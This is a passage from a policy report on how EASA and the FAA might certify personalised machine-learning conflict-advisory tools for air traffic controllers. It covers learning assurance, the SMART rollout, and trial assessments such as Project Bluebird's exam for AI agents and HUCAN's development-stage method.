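### Learning assurance for many models

EASA's term for the evidence behind a trained model is learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains it as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must then meet its requirements, handle new cases (generalisation) and withstand disturbances such as noisy inputs (robustness). The paper, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes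 EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 of March 2024, the guidance on which the proposal builds.

Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data management, training and verification of the model, which makes a W. Developers have to document the whole path from raw data to delivered model for every version. For 20 controllers whose profiles are updated twice a year, that means 40 sets of training data, training runs and test results annually. Most of this can be automated, but the software that trains or tests the profiles may itself need to be qualified if the provider doesn't check its output independently.

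Issue 2 may also conflict with the previous section's plan to give the profiles a lower assurance level than the runtime check that guards them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level merely because the trained model is one part of a larger system. A manufacturer would need to agree early with EASA on whether an independent check would justify a lower level.

#### The controller as part of the operational domain

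The operational domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. EASA also uses a more detailed version, the operational design domain, for the AI part alone. For a conflict tool, the conditions would include the sector, traffic density, crossing angles, aircraft speeds and time available. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that EASA treats the domain as a stand-in for traceability, because an assessor can at least check that the developers had planned for the situation.

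In a personalised tool, the user is one of those conditions. Even in the same sector and traffic, each profile is valid only for the person whose decisions trained it. The tool must therefore identify who is at the workstation, and a login left active after a handover becomes a safety problem.

The domain can also differ between profiles. If engineers divide conflicts into 12 bands of crossing angle, five of speed difference and five of available time, they get 300 combinations. A controller who has made 600 recorded decisions has supplied an average of two per combination, but many combinations will have none because traffic follows a few main routes. One controller's profile could therefore cover steep crossings when a colleague's does not. The group-profile fallback suggested for unfamiliar sectors could work here too, but the controller would need to see that the tool had switched.

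*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives for the operational design domain but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Developers will therefore have to work out much of the method themselves.

#### Data that represents both the traffic and the person

EASA wants training, validation and test data to represent the conditions of use, and the data sets to be independent of each other. Data for a personal model has to represent both the traffic and the controller, including how that person works late in a shift or in bad weather. Thirty-six decisions from a single afternoon in a simulator are very unlikely to cover all of this.

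It is difficult to keep test data independent of training data when all of it comes from one person in one sector. Guleria split each controller's conflicts at random, which put near-copies of the same crossing in both sets. Holding back an entire crossing would test whether the model works in a new situation, and holding back the most recent month would test whether the controller's habits have lasted. A profile could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

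EASA's guidance also asks developers to verify that labels are correct. For a photograph of a runway, they can check whether an object labelled as an aircraft is one. In personalised decision support, the label is whatever the controller did, so checking it against the radar log confirms only what happened. The instructor would judge whether anybody should copy it in the review suggested earlier.

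#### Generalisation for each controller

Concept Paper Issue 2 asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, meaning a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new cases than in its tests. In a simple version, engineers test a frozen model on *n* new conflicts and observe an error rate *e*. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the test will yield an *e* for which the model's true error rate is no higher than

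*e* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

At 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) with 100 test conflicts, the bound is about 12 percentage points above the observed error. The formula assumes that the test conflicts are independent of each other and of the training data, and come from the same mix of situations as the conflicts in service. Each profile needs its own bound, and therefore its own test results, as well as its own safety criterion.

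How demanding this is depends on what counts as an error. Checking whether an advisory matches the controller's own choice requires that controller's decisions, which are scarce. Safe separation doesn't depend on the controller's preferences, so engineers can run every profile through the same million simulated conflicts and count the advisories that fail to keep two aircraft 5 NM apart. An assessor could therefore demand strong evidence that each profile is safe and accept much weaker evidence that it matches the controller, as long as a poor match only annoys the controller.

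Testing alone may still not satisfy EASA. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour across a very large range of inputs, which is why researchers are working on mathematical proofs about neural networks. An early solver called Reluplex checked ten properties of networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. That version of ACAS Xu used 45 small networks for different circumstances, so engineers have already checked a family of frozen models against shared requirements. Each network had only five inputs, and a conflict tool that processes data for a whole sector, or an image like the Solution Space Diagram, would be far harder to analyse.

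#### Explanations for the user and for everyone else

EASA distinguishes the explanation a controller needs while working from the technical one that engineers and investigators need. The explanation for the controller has to be relevant, understandable and timely. "You usually turn the later aircraft behind" would meet that description, but it explains only why the advice is familiar, which doesn't help the controller judge whether the turn is a good idea today. Showing the predicted separation and the extra distance would help more, even if it made controllers less willing to accept the advice, as it did in some of MAHALO's conflicts.

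Colleagues who take over the sector may also need to understand personalised advice, and investigators may have to reconstruct it months later. For investigators, the tool should log the profile version along with any memory or physiological estimate that affected the advice.

### Human factors, ethics and monitoring

According to 120magl, the proposal's human factors requirements go beyond explanation to include shared situational awareness between the person and the AI, and ways to manage errors. 120magl's air traffic example is a conflict assistant whose advice the controller can override instantly. All the prototypes that only advise already meet this condition in principle.

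EASA's ethics assessment includes privacy, unfair bias and the loss of skills. In personalised tools, unfair bias could mean worse models for controllers who work part-time, have recently qualified or often use level changes, because their decisions are fewer or harder to represent. If managers then rely on the tool to set sector capacity, those controllers could look less capable than their colleagues.

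One objective seems to apply at the wrong level. According to EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, developers of level 2 systems must ensure there is no risk of attachment, addiction or manipulation of the user's behaviour. The survey of personalised tools suggested a gradual shift from imitation to efficiency, which is designed to change the user's behaviour. But a tool that only advises belongs at level 1B, so the objective would not cover it. EASA could fix this by applying the objective to any system that adapts to an individual.

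After introducing a system, organisations have to define performance indicators, look for deviations and keep traceable records. A falling acceptance rate is an ambiguous indicator, because the traffic may have changed, the profile may be out of date, or the controller may have become more careful, which is an improvement. Tracking how well the group model would have predicted the same decisions could help separate these explanations. If the personal and group models get worse together, the traffic is more likely to have changed than one person's habits.

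### Concept Paper Issue 3, MLEAP and the industry standard

EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and announced that the new issue extends the paper to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Developers can do reinforcement learning entirely in simulation and then freeze the result, so guidance on it could make approval of MAHALO's optimised model feasible without allowing any tool to learn from live traffic. EASA did not mention relaxing the bar on learning in service in its announcement.

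*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two other ideas in Issue 3 that matter for personalised tools. An EASA board could decide to lower a system's assurance level by one, within limits, if the system makes operations demonstrably safer. Nobody could claim this benefit for personalisation yet, because experiments have hardly ever measured its effect on safety. Developers could also gather experience by running a system in "shadow operations", in which a conflict tool, for example, could calculate advisories without displaying them. This would provide realistic test data, and the recorded decisions would be free of the feedback loop because the controller never saw the advice.

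EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project looked for practical ways to assess generalisation, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data. Its test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft, and ACAS Xu. None of these fits a model to each user, so developers of personalised tools could use the methods but would have to work out how to apply them to small amounts of data from one person.

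Engineers also need an industry standard that turns EASA's objectives into a working process. The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are jointly writing one, named ED-324 and ARP6983. Slides by SAE International (2025) show that the draft covered only supervised, offline learning and, for ground systems, nothing stricter than assurance level AL3. If AL2 means the same in both documents, a conflict tool at that level would fall within EASA's proposal but outside the draft standard, and its manufacturer would have to agree another method with EASA.

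| Document | Training covered | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Mainly supervised, offline | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised, offline | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September |
| Second AI proposal | To apply the general rules to each field | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
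| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Consultation closed on 12 August 2026; still marked as proposed on 5 December |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised, offline | Draft in August 2025 |

AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported the September position from EASA's AI conference in Cologne. Until the rules are final, EASA can base special conditions for individual products on the concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it was already doing so for early applicants from the aircraft industry. A manufacturer of a personalised tool could therefore approach EASA now, but would have to propose much of the evidence itself.

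### Pilots' objections to the proposal

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants people to remain the sole decision-makers. It told Halldale it would caution against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This position conflicts with EASA's level 2, which includes systems that decide and act under supervision. A purely advisory conflict tool mostly avoids this disagreement.

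ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or trace how they reach decisions. EASA, commenting to the journalist rather than replying to ECA, described explainability and human-centred design as the way operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. The two positions differ in how much people must understand. A controller can see the heading, the predicted separation and the extra distance even if nobody can explain how a neural network arrived at them. That may be acceptable under EASA's approach if there are other safeguards, but not under a strict reading of ECA's. MAHALO's idea of a shared model with an adjustable margin comes a little closer to meeting ECA's test, since at least the personal part would be a single visible number.

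The pilots' third concern is data. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), which ECA wrote with the international pilots' federation, calls for strong data governance and privacy protection. ECA told Halldale that companies should use professionals' data only with their collective consent and under an agreement that compensates them collectively for the data's commercial value, and should never use it to punish them. EASA's answers to Halldale covered traceability, quality, bias and the handling of personal data, but did not address consent or payment.

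Controllers have at least as strong a case as pilots, because a personal profile is built entirely from one individual's work. A manufacturer might use the same recordings to improve the group model and then sell it to other control centres. Collective consent would also not settle what happens to a controller who objects when the union has agreed. Letting that controller use the group profile would be technically easy, but the provider must first have shown that the sector is just as safe without the personal one.

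## The American approach and the SMART rollout

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, runs most air traffic control and oversees the safety of that service. A company with a personalised conflict-advisory tool would therefore be selling it to the agency that decides whether it is safe. European law separates the control centre that runs the service from the authority that oversees it. The FAA works out project by project what evidence it needs, while EASA is writing general AI rules first.

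### How the FAA approves its own equipment

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization (ATO) runs the control centres and towers. In 2005, the FAA set up a separate internal body, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, to regulate the ATO. When the ATO wants to introduce a new tool, a panel of specialists describes the change, identifies the hazards, rates their severity and likelihood, and proposes ways to reduce the risk. Managers then sign to accept the remaining risk. The ATO can approve most changes itself, but the oversight service must approve the safety measures for any hazard that the panel initially rates as high risk.

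For large purchases, the FAA ties this work to its acquisition process. A programme updates its safety assessment as it moves through the major decisions, and the in-service decision then permits operational use. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, written with NASA in response to a 2018 law, describes standards such as DO-278A as the main way to ensure rigorous software design. According to the plan, the agency's existing verification and testing will probably need to expand for AI, because these methods rely on traceable requirements and repeatable results.

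A manufacturer of aircraft equipment, by contrast, is an outside applicant and must show the FAA that the equipment performs its intended function and that any failure has acceptably limited effects. It then receives a formal approval, which it can use to sell the product to many customers. For a control-room tool, the FAA only gives permission to use it in its own facilities, so the tool's manufacturer would have no American certificate to show EASA.

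The American arrangement depends heavily on the FAA's willingness to criticise itself. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found there had been warning signs. In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, Bedford told senators that the agency had the data but failed to act on it. He has since reorganised the FAA and created an integrated safety management organisation, so some of the responsibilities described above may have moved. A personalised tool would test the new structure, because a profile that gets slightly worse with each update produces the kind of gradual warning the agency missed.

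### Learned and learning AI

In July 2024, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* introduced a distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. These correspond to frozen models and online learning. The FAA avoids the word "online" because readers might think it refers to an internet connection.

Developers of learned AI can collect data in service and train an update, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA wants the effort to be proportionate but does not specify how much checking a small revision needs. This matters for personal profiles because a centre with 200 controllers, each with a profile updated twice a year, would produce 400 versions annually, more than one a day. That is too many for a panel to meet about each one, though an automated set of tests could handle them.

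The FAA argues that nobody can qualify every version of an AI that keeps learning in use, so the evidence has to cover the learning process itself. It suggests active monitoring or recurrent certification, and thinks new regulations may be necessary. In 2024 it gave this work low priority and expected the work to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. Unlike EASA, which proposes to bar online learning, the FAA leaves it open as a possibility, but a manufacturer could do little with that yet.

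The roadmap favours starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, or with experimental aircraft and small drones. Companies and the FAA would then use that experience to develop methods for more critical functions.

Two other passages are relevant to personalised tools, although neither mentions them. One considers a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than others. Its designer would have to show that it works for the entire community of pilots. By the same principle, a manufacturer could not rely on good average performance if one controller's profile performed poorly.

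The other concerns runtime assurance, in which a second system limits what the AI can do. The FAA asks why designers do not use the second system as the primary one if it can guarantee a safe result. For a conflict-advisory tool, there is a good answer, because a runtime check can reject an unsafe heading without being able to choose between several safe ones. The FAA also asks how confident designers can be in the second system, which is harder to answer when that system depends on predicting where the aircraft will go.

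### How far this covers ground systems

The roadmap mainly covers aircraft and related systems used in flight. It mentions air traffic management as an area where AI might improve safety, but it excludes AI that makes airspace use more efficient, and it provides no assurance method for control-room software.

The earlier research plan comes closer, because it covers any software that supports air traffic management. It assumes that developers have "locked" the algorithm before deployment, and the cases it lists for study include updates to previously certified AI software. A retrained profile would be such an update. But the plan only sets out how the FAA would research, test and introduce a certification framework, not what evidence a manufacturer should provide.

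The roadmap scheduled draft policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026, but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommends developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and it too concentrates on aircraft.

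The FAA also has reservations about the draft joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that it meets them:

- precision, or how closely its output matches the expected output
- behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain
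- expected error in use
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

For a personalised tool, this approach would mean measuring every profile, even if all came from the same training process. Engineers could test sensitivity fairly easily by moving an aircraft's reported position by a tenth of a mile and seeing whether the advised turn switches from left to right. Completeness is much harder to test when the data consist of one controller's decisions. The manufacturer would also have to define the "expected output", which could be what the controller would do or what a good controller should do.

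### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace took a neural network through the FAA's case-by-case process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to pilots. It uses a compact network instead of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-risk function. They classified it at design assurance level D, the lowest level in DO-178C that requires any evidence. Level D corresponds to AL5 in the ground standard.

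Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain. It also explained how engineers had collected and prepared the data and trained the network, including their choice of tools and parameters. It gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle novel certification questions on a particular project. The agreement covers several of the FAA's technical standards for equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands merely because the network was one component of the software.

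Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can handle machine learning if applicants supply enough evidence. One of the paper's three authors works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account. An issue paper settles how an applicant can show compliance, which is narrower than approving the finished equipment.

This case was easier than one for a personalised conflict tool would be. Level D requires only 26 of DO-178C's 71 objectives and does not require engineers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, so it avoids much of the difficulty of applying the standard to neural networks. Collins could also presumably check the result of any test case against the original algorithm. A controller's profile has no such reference, because the controller may solve the same conflict differently another day.

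The consequences of a mistake differ too. A poor cruise level normally wastes fuel, and the pilot needs a controller's clearance before changing level. A conflict tool would advise the controller, who would otherwise catch the mistake. The tool's manufacturer would struggle to justify the ground equivalent of level D without a convincing runtime check.

### SMART, a planning tool already in use

The FAA's most visible AI project on the ground is SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced in June that Air Space Intelligence would supply SMART and a replacement for the FAA's ageing traffic-flow system. The 12-year contract for both is worth about $875 million.

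SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts congestion and recommends changes to routes and departure times. In *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, Davis describes SMART as predictive machine learning rather than generative AI.

SMART's users are traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across the airspace. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* explains that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre forwards them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. When the FAA says SMART predicts "conflicts", it appears to mean clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, not aircraft about to lose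 separation.

The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. On 10 November it extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period.

#### The public evidence

The FAA says SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and a total of 30 hours saved. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) reports that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with.

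The FAA also did not say how often facilities accepted SMART's recommendations. The 180 flights could be 90% of 200 recommendations or 10% of 1,800. An average for the rerouted flights leaves out any delay to other flights in the airspace they used.

The public evidence on safety is thinner. Officials told Davis that phased testing, staff training and assessments preceded the national expansion, and that an operations centre reviews recommendations around the clock. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. Bedford added that a safety officer was working on the project and that SMART was separate from the systems controllers use. Bedford did not name any benchmarks when asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand.

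These statements describe precautions but give no results. An assessor would also want to see the list of hazards, the assurance level, the test results and the criteria that SMART had to meet before the FAA expanded it.

#### Criticism and replies

WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union told NPR it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. Lawmakers wrote in October that some frontline staff had only a few days' notice and others had none, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. They asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency answered their questions. These included how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an incident, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers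 Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*.

A few days later, 23 House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments, its plans to test and certify the software, and its performance standards. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that the lawmakers also feared SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. "Hallucinate" usually describes generative AI, but a predictive system can also give a wrong forecast.

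By late November, lawmakers still had no substantive evidence that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that they also wrote to the agency about possible retaliation against employees who questioned the pace of the expansion. They mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November in the letter, but the FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a cause.

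Shepardson reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge. Bedford's point about separate systems is the stronger reply, because the separation makes it unlikely that a fault in SMART could directly send two aircraft towards each other.

However, SMART could affect safety indirectly. If it underestimated a storm and managers accepted its advice, too many flights could arrive in one sector at once. Controllers would still have authority to separate them, but they would have more conflicts to solve and less time for each. The human reviews and existing limits on sector traffic may well prevent this, and a published safety assessment could show how.

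The FAA could also describe SMART's purpose more clearly. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety. Yet the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says SMART helps controllers keep aircraft separated. An assessor needs a settled description of a tool's purpose before deciding how much evidence to require.

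### What SMART means for personalised tools

The FAA took SMART from contract announcement to national use in less than five months, which shows that it can move quickly when an AI tool only advises on planning and people review its recommendations. It chose a low-criticality function, as it prefers, but started in some of the country's most complex airspace.

SMART is not known to be personalised. Its recommendations depend on traffic, weather, capacity and staffing, and nothing in the FAA's descriptions suggests that two managers would get different advice in the same situation. Its rollout therefore provides no evidence about how to approve individual profiles or whether personalised advice is safe.

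The SMART rollout doesn't show whether the FAA would accept online learning. The FAA says SMART continuously updates its forecasts and recommendations, but a frozen model also does that when it receives new weather data. The fact sheet doesn't say whether the model itself changes in service.

SMART's layers of human review would not transfer to a tool for resolving conflicts, because planners can work hours or days ahead, while a controller may have only a few minutes to resolve a conflict. Air Space Intelligence could build SMART without the controllers' union, but a personalised tool would need more cooperation from staff because a company cannot build personal profiles without controllers' recorded decisions.

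### Many profiles under each system

The table compares how the two systems would probably handle a conflict tool with a frozen profile for each controller.

| Question | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the tool? | The FAA, which would also buy and operate it | EASA certifies the product; each provider assesses the change, and its national authority may review it |
| Can one approval cover many profiles? | The FAA could agree to a tested range for this project | The certificate could describe a range, but no rule settles this |
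| What happens after retraining? | The roadmap's approach to aircraft suggests new assurance for each version | The manufacturer and EASA must settle whether the change is minor or major |
| How widely does approval apply? | Potentially all 22 en-route centres | The certificate applies across the EU, but each provider needs its own safety assessment |

The American route could be faster for a first tool. The FAA could agree on the model structure, the training procedure and the tests for every profile without first writing a general rule. Because the US has one national provider, the FAA could also use the same procedure everywhere, while European authorities might classify identical updates differently.

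However, other manufacturers may learn little from the agreement, because issue papers are normally confidential, although the FAA publishes any special conditions that result. A second company might have to negotiate the same questions again. EASA's route is slower, but it should eventually give every manufacturer the same public requirements. Europe also separates the provider that wants the tool more clearly from the authorities that can refuse it, which is valuable when a provider is under pressure to reduce delays.

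The FAA's preference for small steps suggests starting with a less critical use of personalisation than conflict advice, such as learning when each controller likes a reminder about routine handovers. A badly timed reminder would usually be only a nuisance, as long as controllers did not come to depend on it. The FAA could then work out how to test, archive and update hundreds of profiles before any of them were used to recommend a heading.

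## Trial assessments in Project Bluebird, HUCAN and SafeTeam

No authority has assessed a personalised conflict-advisory tool, but three research projects have tried out parts of such an assessment on other AI tools. In Britain, Project Bluebird tested AI agents with an exam designed for trainee controllers. HUCAN, an EU project, developed a method for assessing a tool repeatedly while engineers are still designing it. SafeTeam, also funded by the EU, asked experts from the British and Spanish aviation authorities to review three prototypes.

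### Bluebird's exam for AI agents

Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic service provider. Its AI agents control simulated traffic themselves instead of advising a controller. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes how the team adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives its new trainees. Trainees attend classes and work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, with another person playing the pilots.

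The course's practical assessments cover 39 objectives in six areas of competence. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors decided which could apply to software. They kept safety, planning, "controlling" (handling the aircraft effectively) and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed). They left out communication, because the agents send instructions straight to the simulator, and human factors, which includes a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

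Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked but, like human trainees, could not see the final exercises. Each agent's exam consisted of three half-hour runs. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded each competence as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and judged each competence satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

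The assessment has no fixed pass mark. A candidate is unlikely to fail for a small, isolated error but may fail for a pattern of errors. To pass, the candidate must be satisfactory in every competence.

#### Checking the simulator and the marking

Bluebird's simulator had to reproduce the college's exercises closely, because a small difference in an aircraft's path could remove a conflict or create a new one. To check this, the researchers used it to replay the instructions that trainees had given in 46 runs at the college. In the three exam exercises, the average error was between 0.17 and 0.26 NM horizontally and between 10 and 37 ft vertically. Instructors considered errors of up to 2.5 NM and 500 ft, half the separation minima, unlikely to change the conflicts. At most 8 per cent of the aircraft in any exercise exceeded those limits, and the researchers checked these aircraft by hand.

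To check the marking, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ranked the runs identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The researchers also report a second measure, Kendall's *W*, of 0.64. This adds little, because it follows almost directly from the first. With *m* instructors, an average correlation of ρ and no tied ranks,

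*W* = (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *m*

With seven instructors and a correlation of 0.59, the formula gives 0.65.

The agreement was far better than chance, and the instructors were as consistent when grading agents as when grading people. But a correlation of 0.59 is modest for an exam in which one instructor grades each run. The certified assessor's review helps, although the assessor relies heavily on that instructor's notes.

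#### Results

The team gave the exam to two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust each aircraft's planned route and levels. The team tested both in January 2025 and retested Hawk in August, after its developers had revised the agent.

| Exam | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
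|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. Falcon did well in coordination because its developers required every solution to meet the agreed exit conditions. In January, Hawk missed three of its exit levels, one of them by enough to involve two other sectors. Its developers then gave exit levels more priority and made Hawk identify conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed level.

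The safety results are the most useful for an assessor. According to the summary comments, neither agent lost separation, yet both failed. The assessor noted that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed six times to "ensure" separation. To ensure separation, trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if they never give another. Suppose an aircraft needs to climb through the level of crossing traffic at flight level 350. A trainee would first clear it to level 340, where it would stay safely below the other aircraft if the radio failed. Clearing it straight to level 370 and planning to turn it later would not ensure separation, even if the turn came in time.

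A runtime check that uses only the predicted distance could miss this. If it predicted 5.2 NM between the two aircraft, it would approve the direct climb, although a slow pilot response or a change in the wind could use up the margin. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a later Bluebird agent that addresses this problem by simulating each plan with different winds, delayed pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact before issuing any instructions. So far, the team has tested Mallard only in simplified scenarios, but a runtime check for an advisory tool could use the same method.

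### An exam in place of software inspection

An exam avoids the traceability problem that makes neural networks hard to certify. Instructors can grade an agent without knowing whether it contains rules, an optimiser or a neural network. Authorities already license human controllers this way, since nobody can inspect a person's brain and trace each decision to a requirement.

Instructors can also judge a whole plan. A series of instructions may keep aircraft apart but leave the sector disorganised, which testing one conflict at a time would not reveal. In January, the assessor noted that Hawk's plans were short-term and did not always account for the bigger picture.

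An exam also has the advantage of testing a personalised tool against an outside standard. An instructor would compare a profile's advice with taught technique, not with its controller's habits, and would probably object to detours as long as controller B's in Guleria's study.

However, an exam result supports fewer conclusions about software than about a person. A trainee who passes the 90 minutes of exercises has also spent months in class, passed written and oral exams, and worked through some 30 other exercises in front of instructors. The assessor can also assume ordinary human abilities that the exam doesn't test. For example, someone who can separate aircraft in Medway will probably notice if the radar picture freezes, and will ask for help. A model could pass the same exercises and then fail because two routes cross at a slightly different angle. Even people must complete further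 training after the basic course before they control live traffic alone.

Three exercises are also too few to reveal rare faults. Suppose they contain 30 conflicts in total, and a profile gives unsafe advice in one conflict in 50. If each conflict is an independent test, the fault has a 55 per cent chance of never appearing (0.98³⁰). The assessor would need about 150 conflicts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

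Instructors may also mark down advice that is safe but unfamiliar. Hawk's run scores for controlling were higher than Falcon's, partly because Hawk's solutions looked more like the techniques instructors teach. Such marking would favour conventional profiles, including some that are less efficient.

An exam therefore works best alongside large automated tests. The tests can find rare violations of known requirements, and instructors can notice a missing requirement, such as ensuring separation if the radio fails. Bluebird's researchers do not present their exam as a route to approval, but they plan to discuss more formal assurance frameworks with the regulator.

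#### Examining a tool that only advises

An advisory tool would need a different exam, because a controller decides whether to follow its advice. If a controller takes part in the exam, the tool may get good marks only because the controller rejected its bad advice. Instructors can see the profile's own faults if the simulator carries out every advisory automatically, but they can't see whether the profile's user would catch them.

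An assessor could run both versions on the same exercises. If a profile makes four serious mistakes on its own and its controller accepts three of them, the pair has a problem that neither the controller's licence nor an average acceptance rate would reveal.

### Re-examining a retrained profile

Retraining can destroy a model's existing skills. Experience rarely does this to controllers, so they do not retake their basic exam every few months. A profile retrained on a winter of strong winds may become worse at handling a summer crossing that it used to solve well. The provider therefore cannot assume that a retrained profile would still pass the assessment it passed before.

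Hawk's second exam is the nearest precedent. Bluebird's researchers describe only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk apparently repeated the same exercises after its developers had revised it using written feedback on them. That is a sensible way to improve a prototype, but it makes the second result weaker evidence of general ability. An assessor of a retrained profile should use new exercises, or at least new versions with different timings and crossing angles. Any exercise that has produced detailed feedback should be used only for practice.

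Full exams would take up a lot of instructors' time. Each takes an hour and a half to observe, so a centre with 20 controllers and two updates a year would need 60 hours of observation annually, and a centre with 200 would need 600. These figures exclude the written reports and the assessor's review.

A cheaper method would be to run the old and new profiles through thousands of simulated conflicts and ask instructors to examine those in which the advice changed materially. They should also examine a random sample of the others, because both profiles could be wrong in the same way.

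Grades from different exams are hard to compare because instructors do not fully agree. If a profile drops from "fully achieved" to "mostly achieved", the cause may be a stricter instructor. To avoid this, the same instructors could grade replays of both versions, mixed together and unlabelled. Bluebird's marking test, which mixed replays of trainees and agents, showed that this is practical.

### HUCAN's assessment during development

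HUCAN's researchers wanted every developer of aviation AI to be able to learn about safety problems while they could still change the design, as Hawk's developers had. HUCAN, short for Holistic Unified Certification Approach for Novel systems, was scheduled to run from September 2023 to February 2026 and cost just under €1 million, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *HUCAN*. Deep Blue, also a partner in CODA, coordinated the project.

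Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues point out in *HUCAN* that developers who leave certification until the end may have to redesign their product or abandon it. Their framework reassesses the design at each stage of development, in terms of both how mature the technology is and how ready it is for its users. It covers ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and environmental and societal sustainability.

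Each assessment follows a cycle of seven steps. The examples below apply it to a personalised conflict tool, which HUCAN did not do.

1. **Set the objectives, scope and criteria.** One criterion might be that a relieving controller can safely take over a half-finished solution.
2. **Describe the whole system.** This includes the people, procedures, equipment and assumptions, such as the assumption that the right profile loads at login.
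3. **Identify varying conditions.** Some are routine, such as differences in reaction time, and others are rare, such as equipment failures. A change of profile at a handover would be routine.
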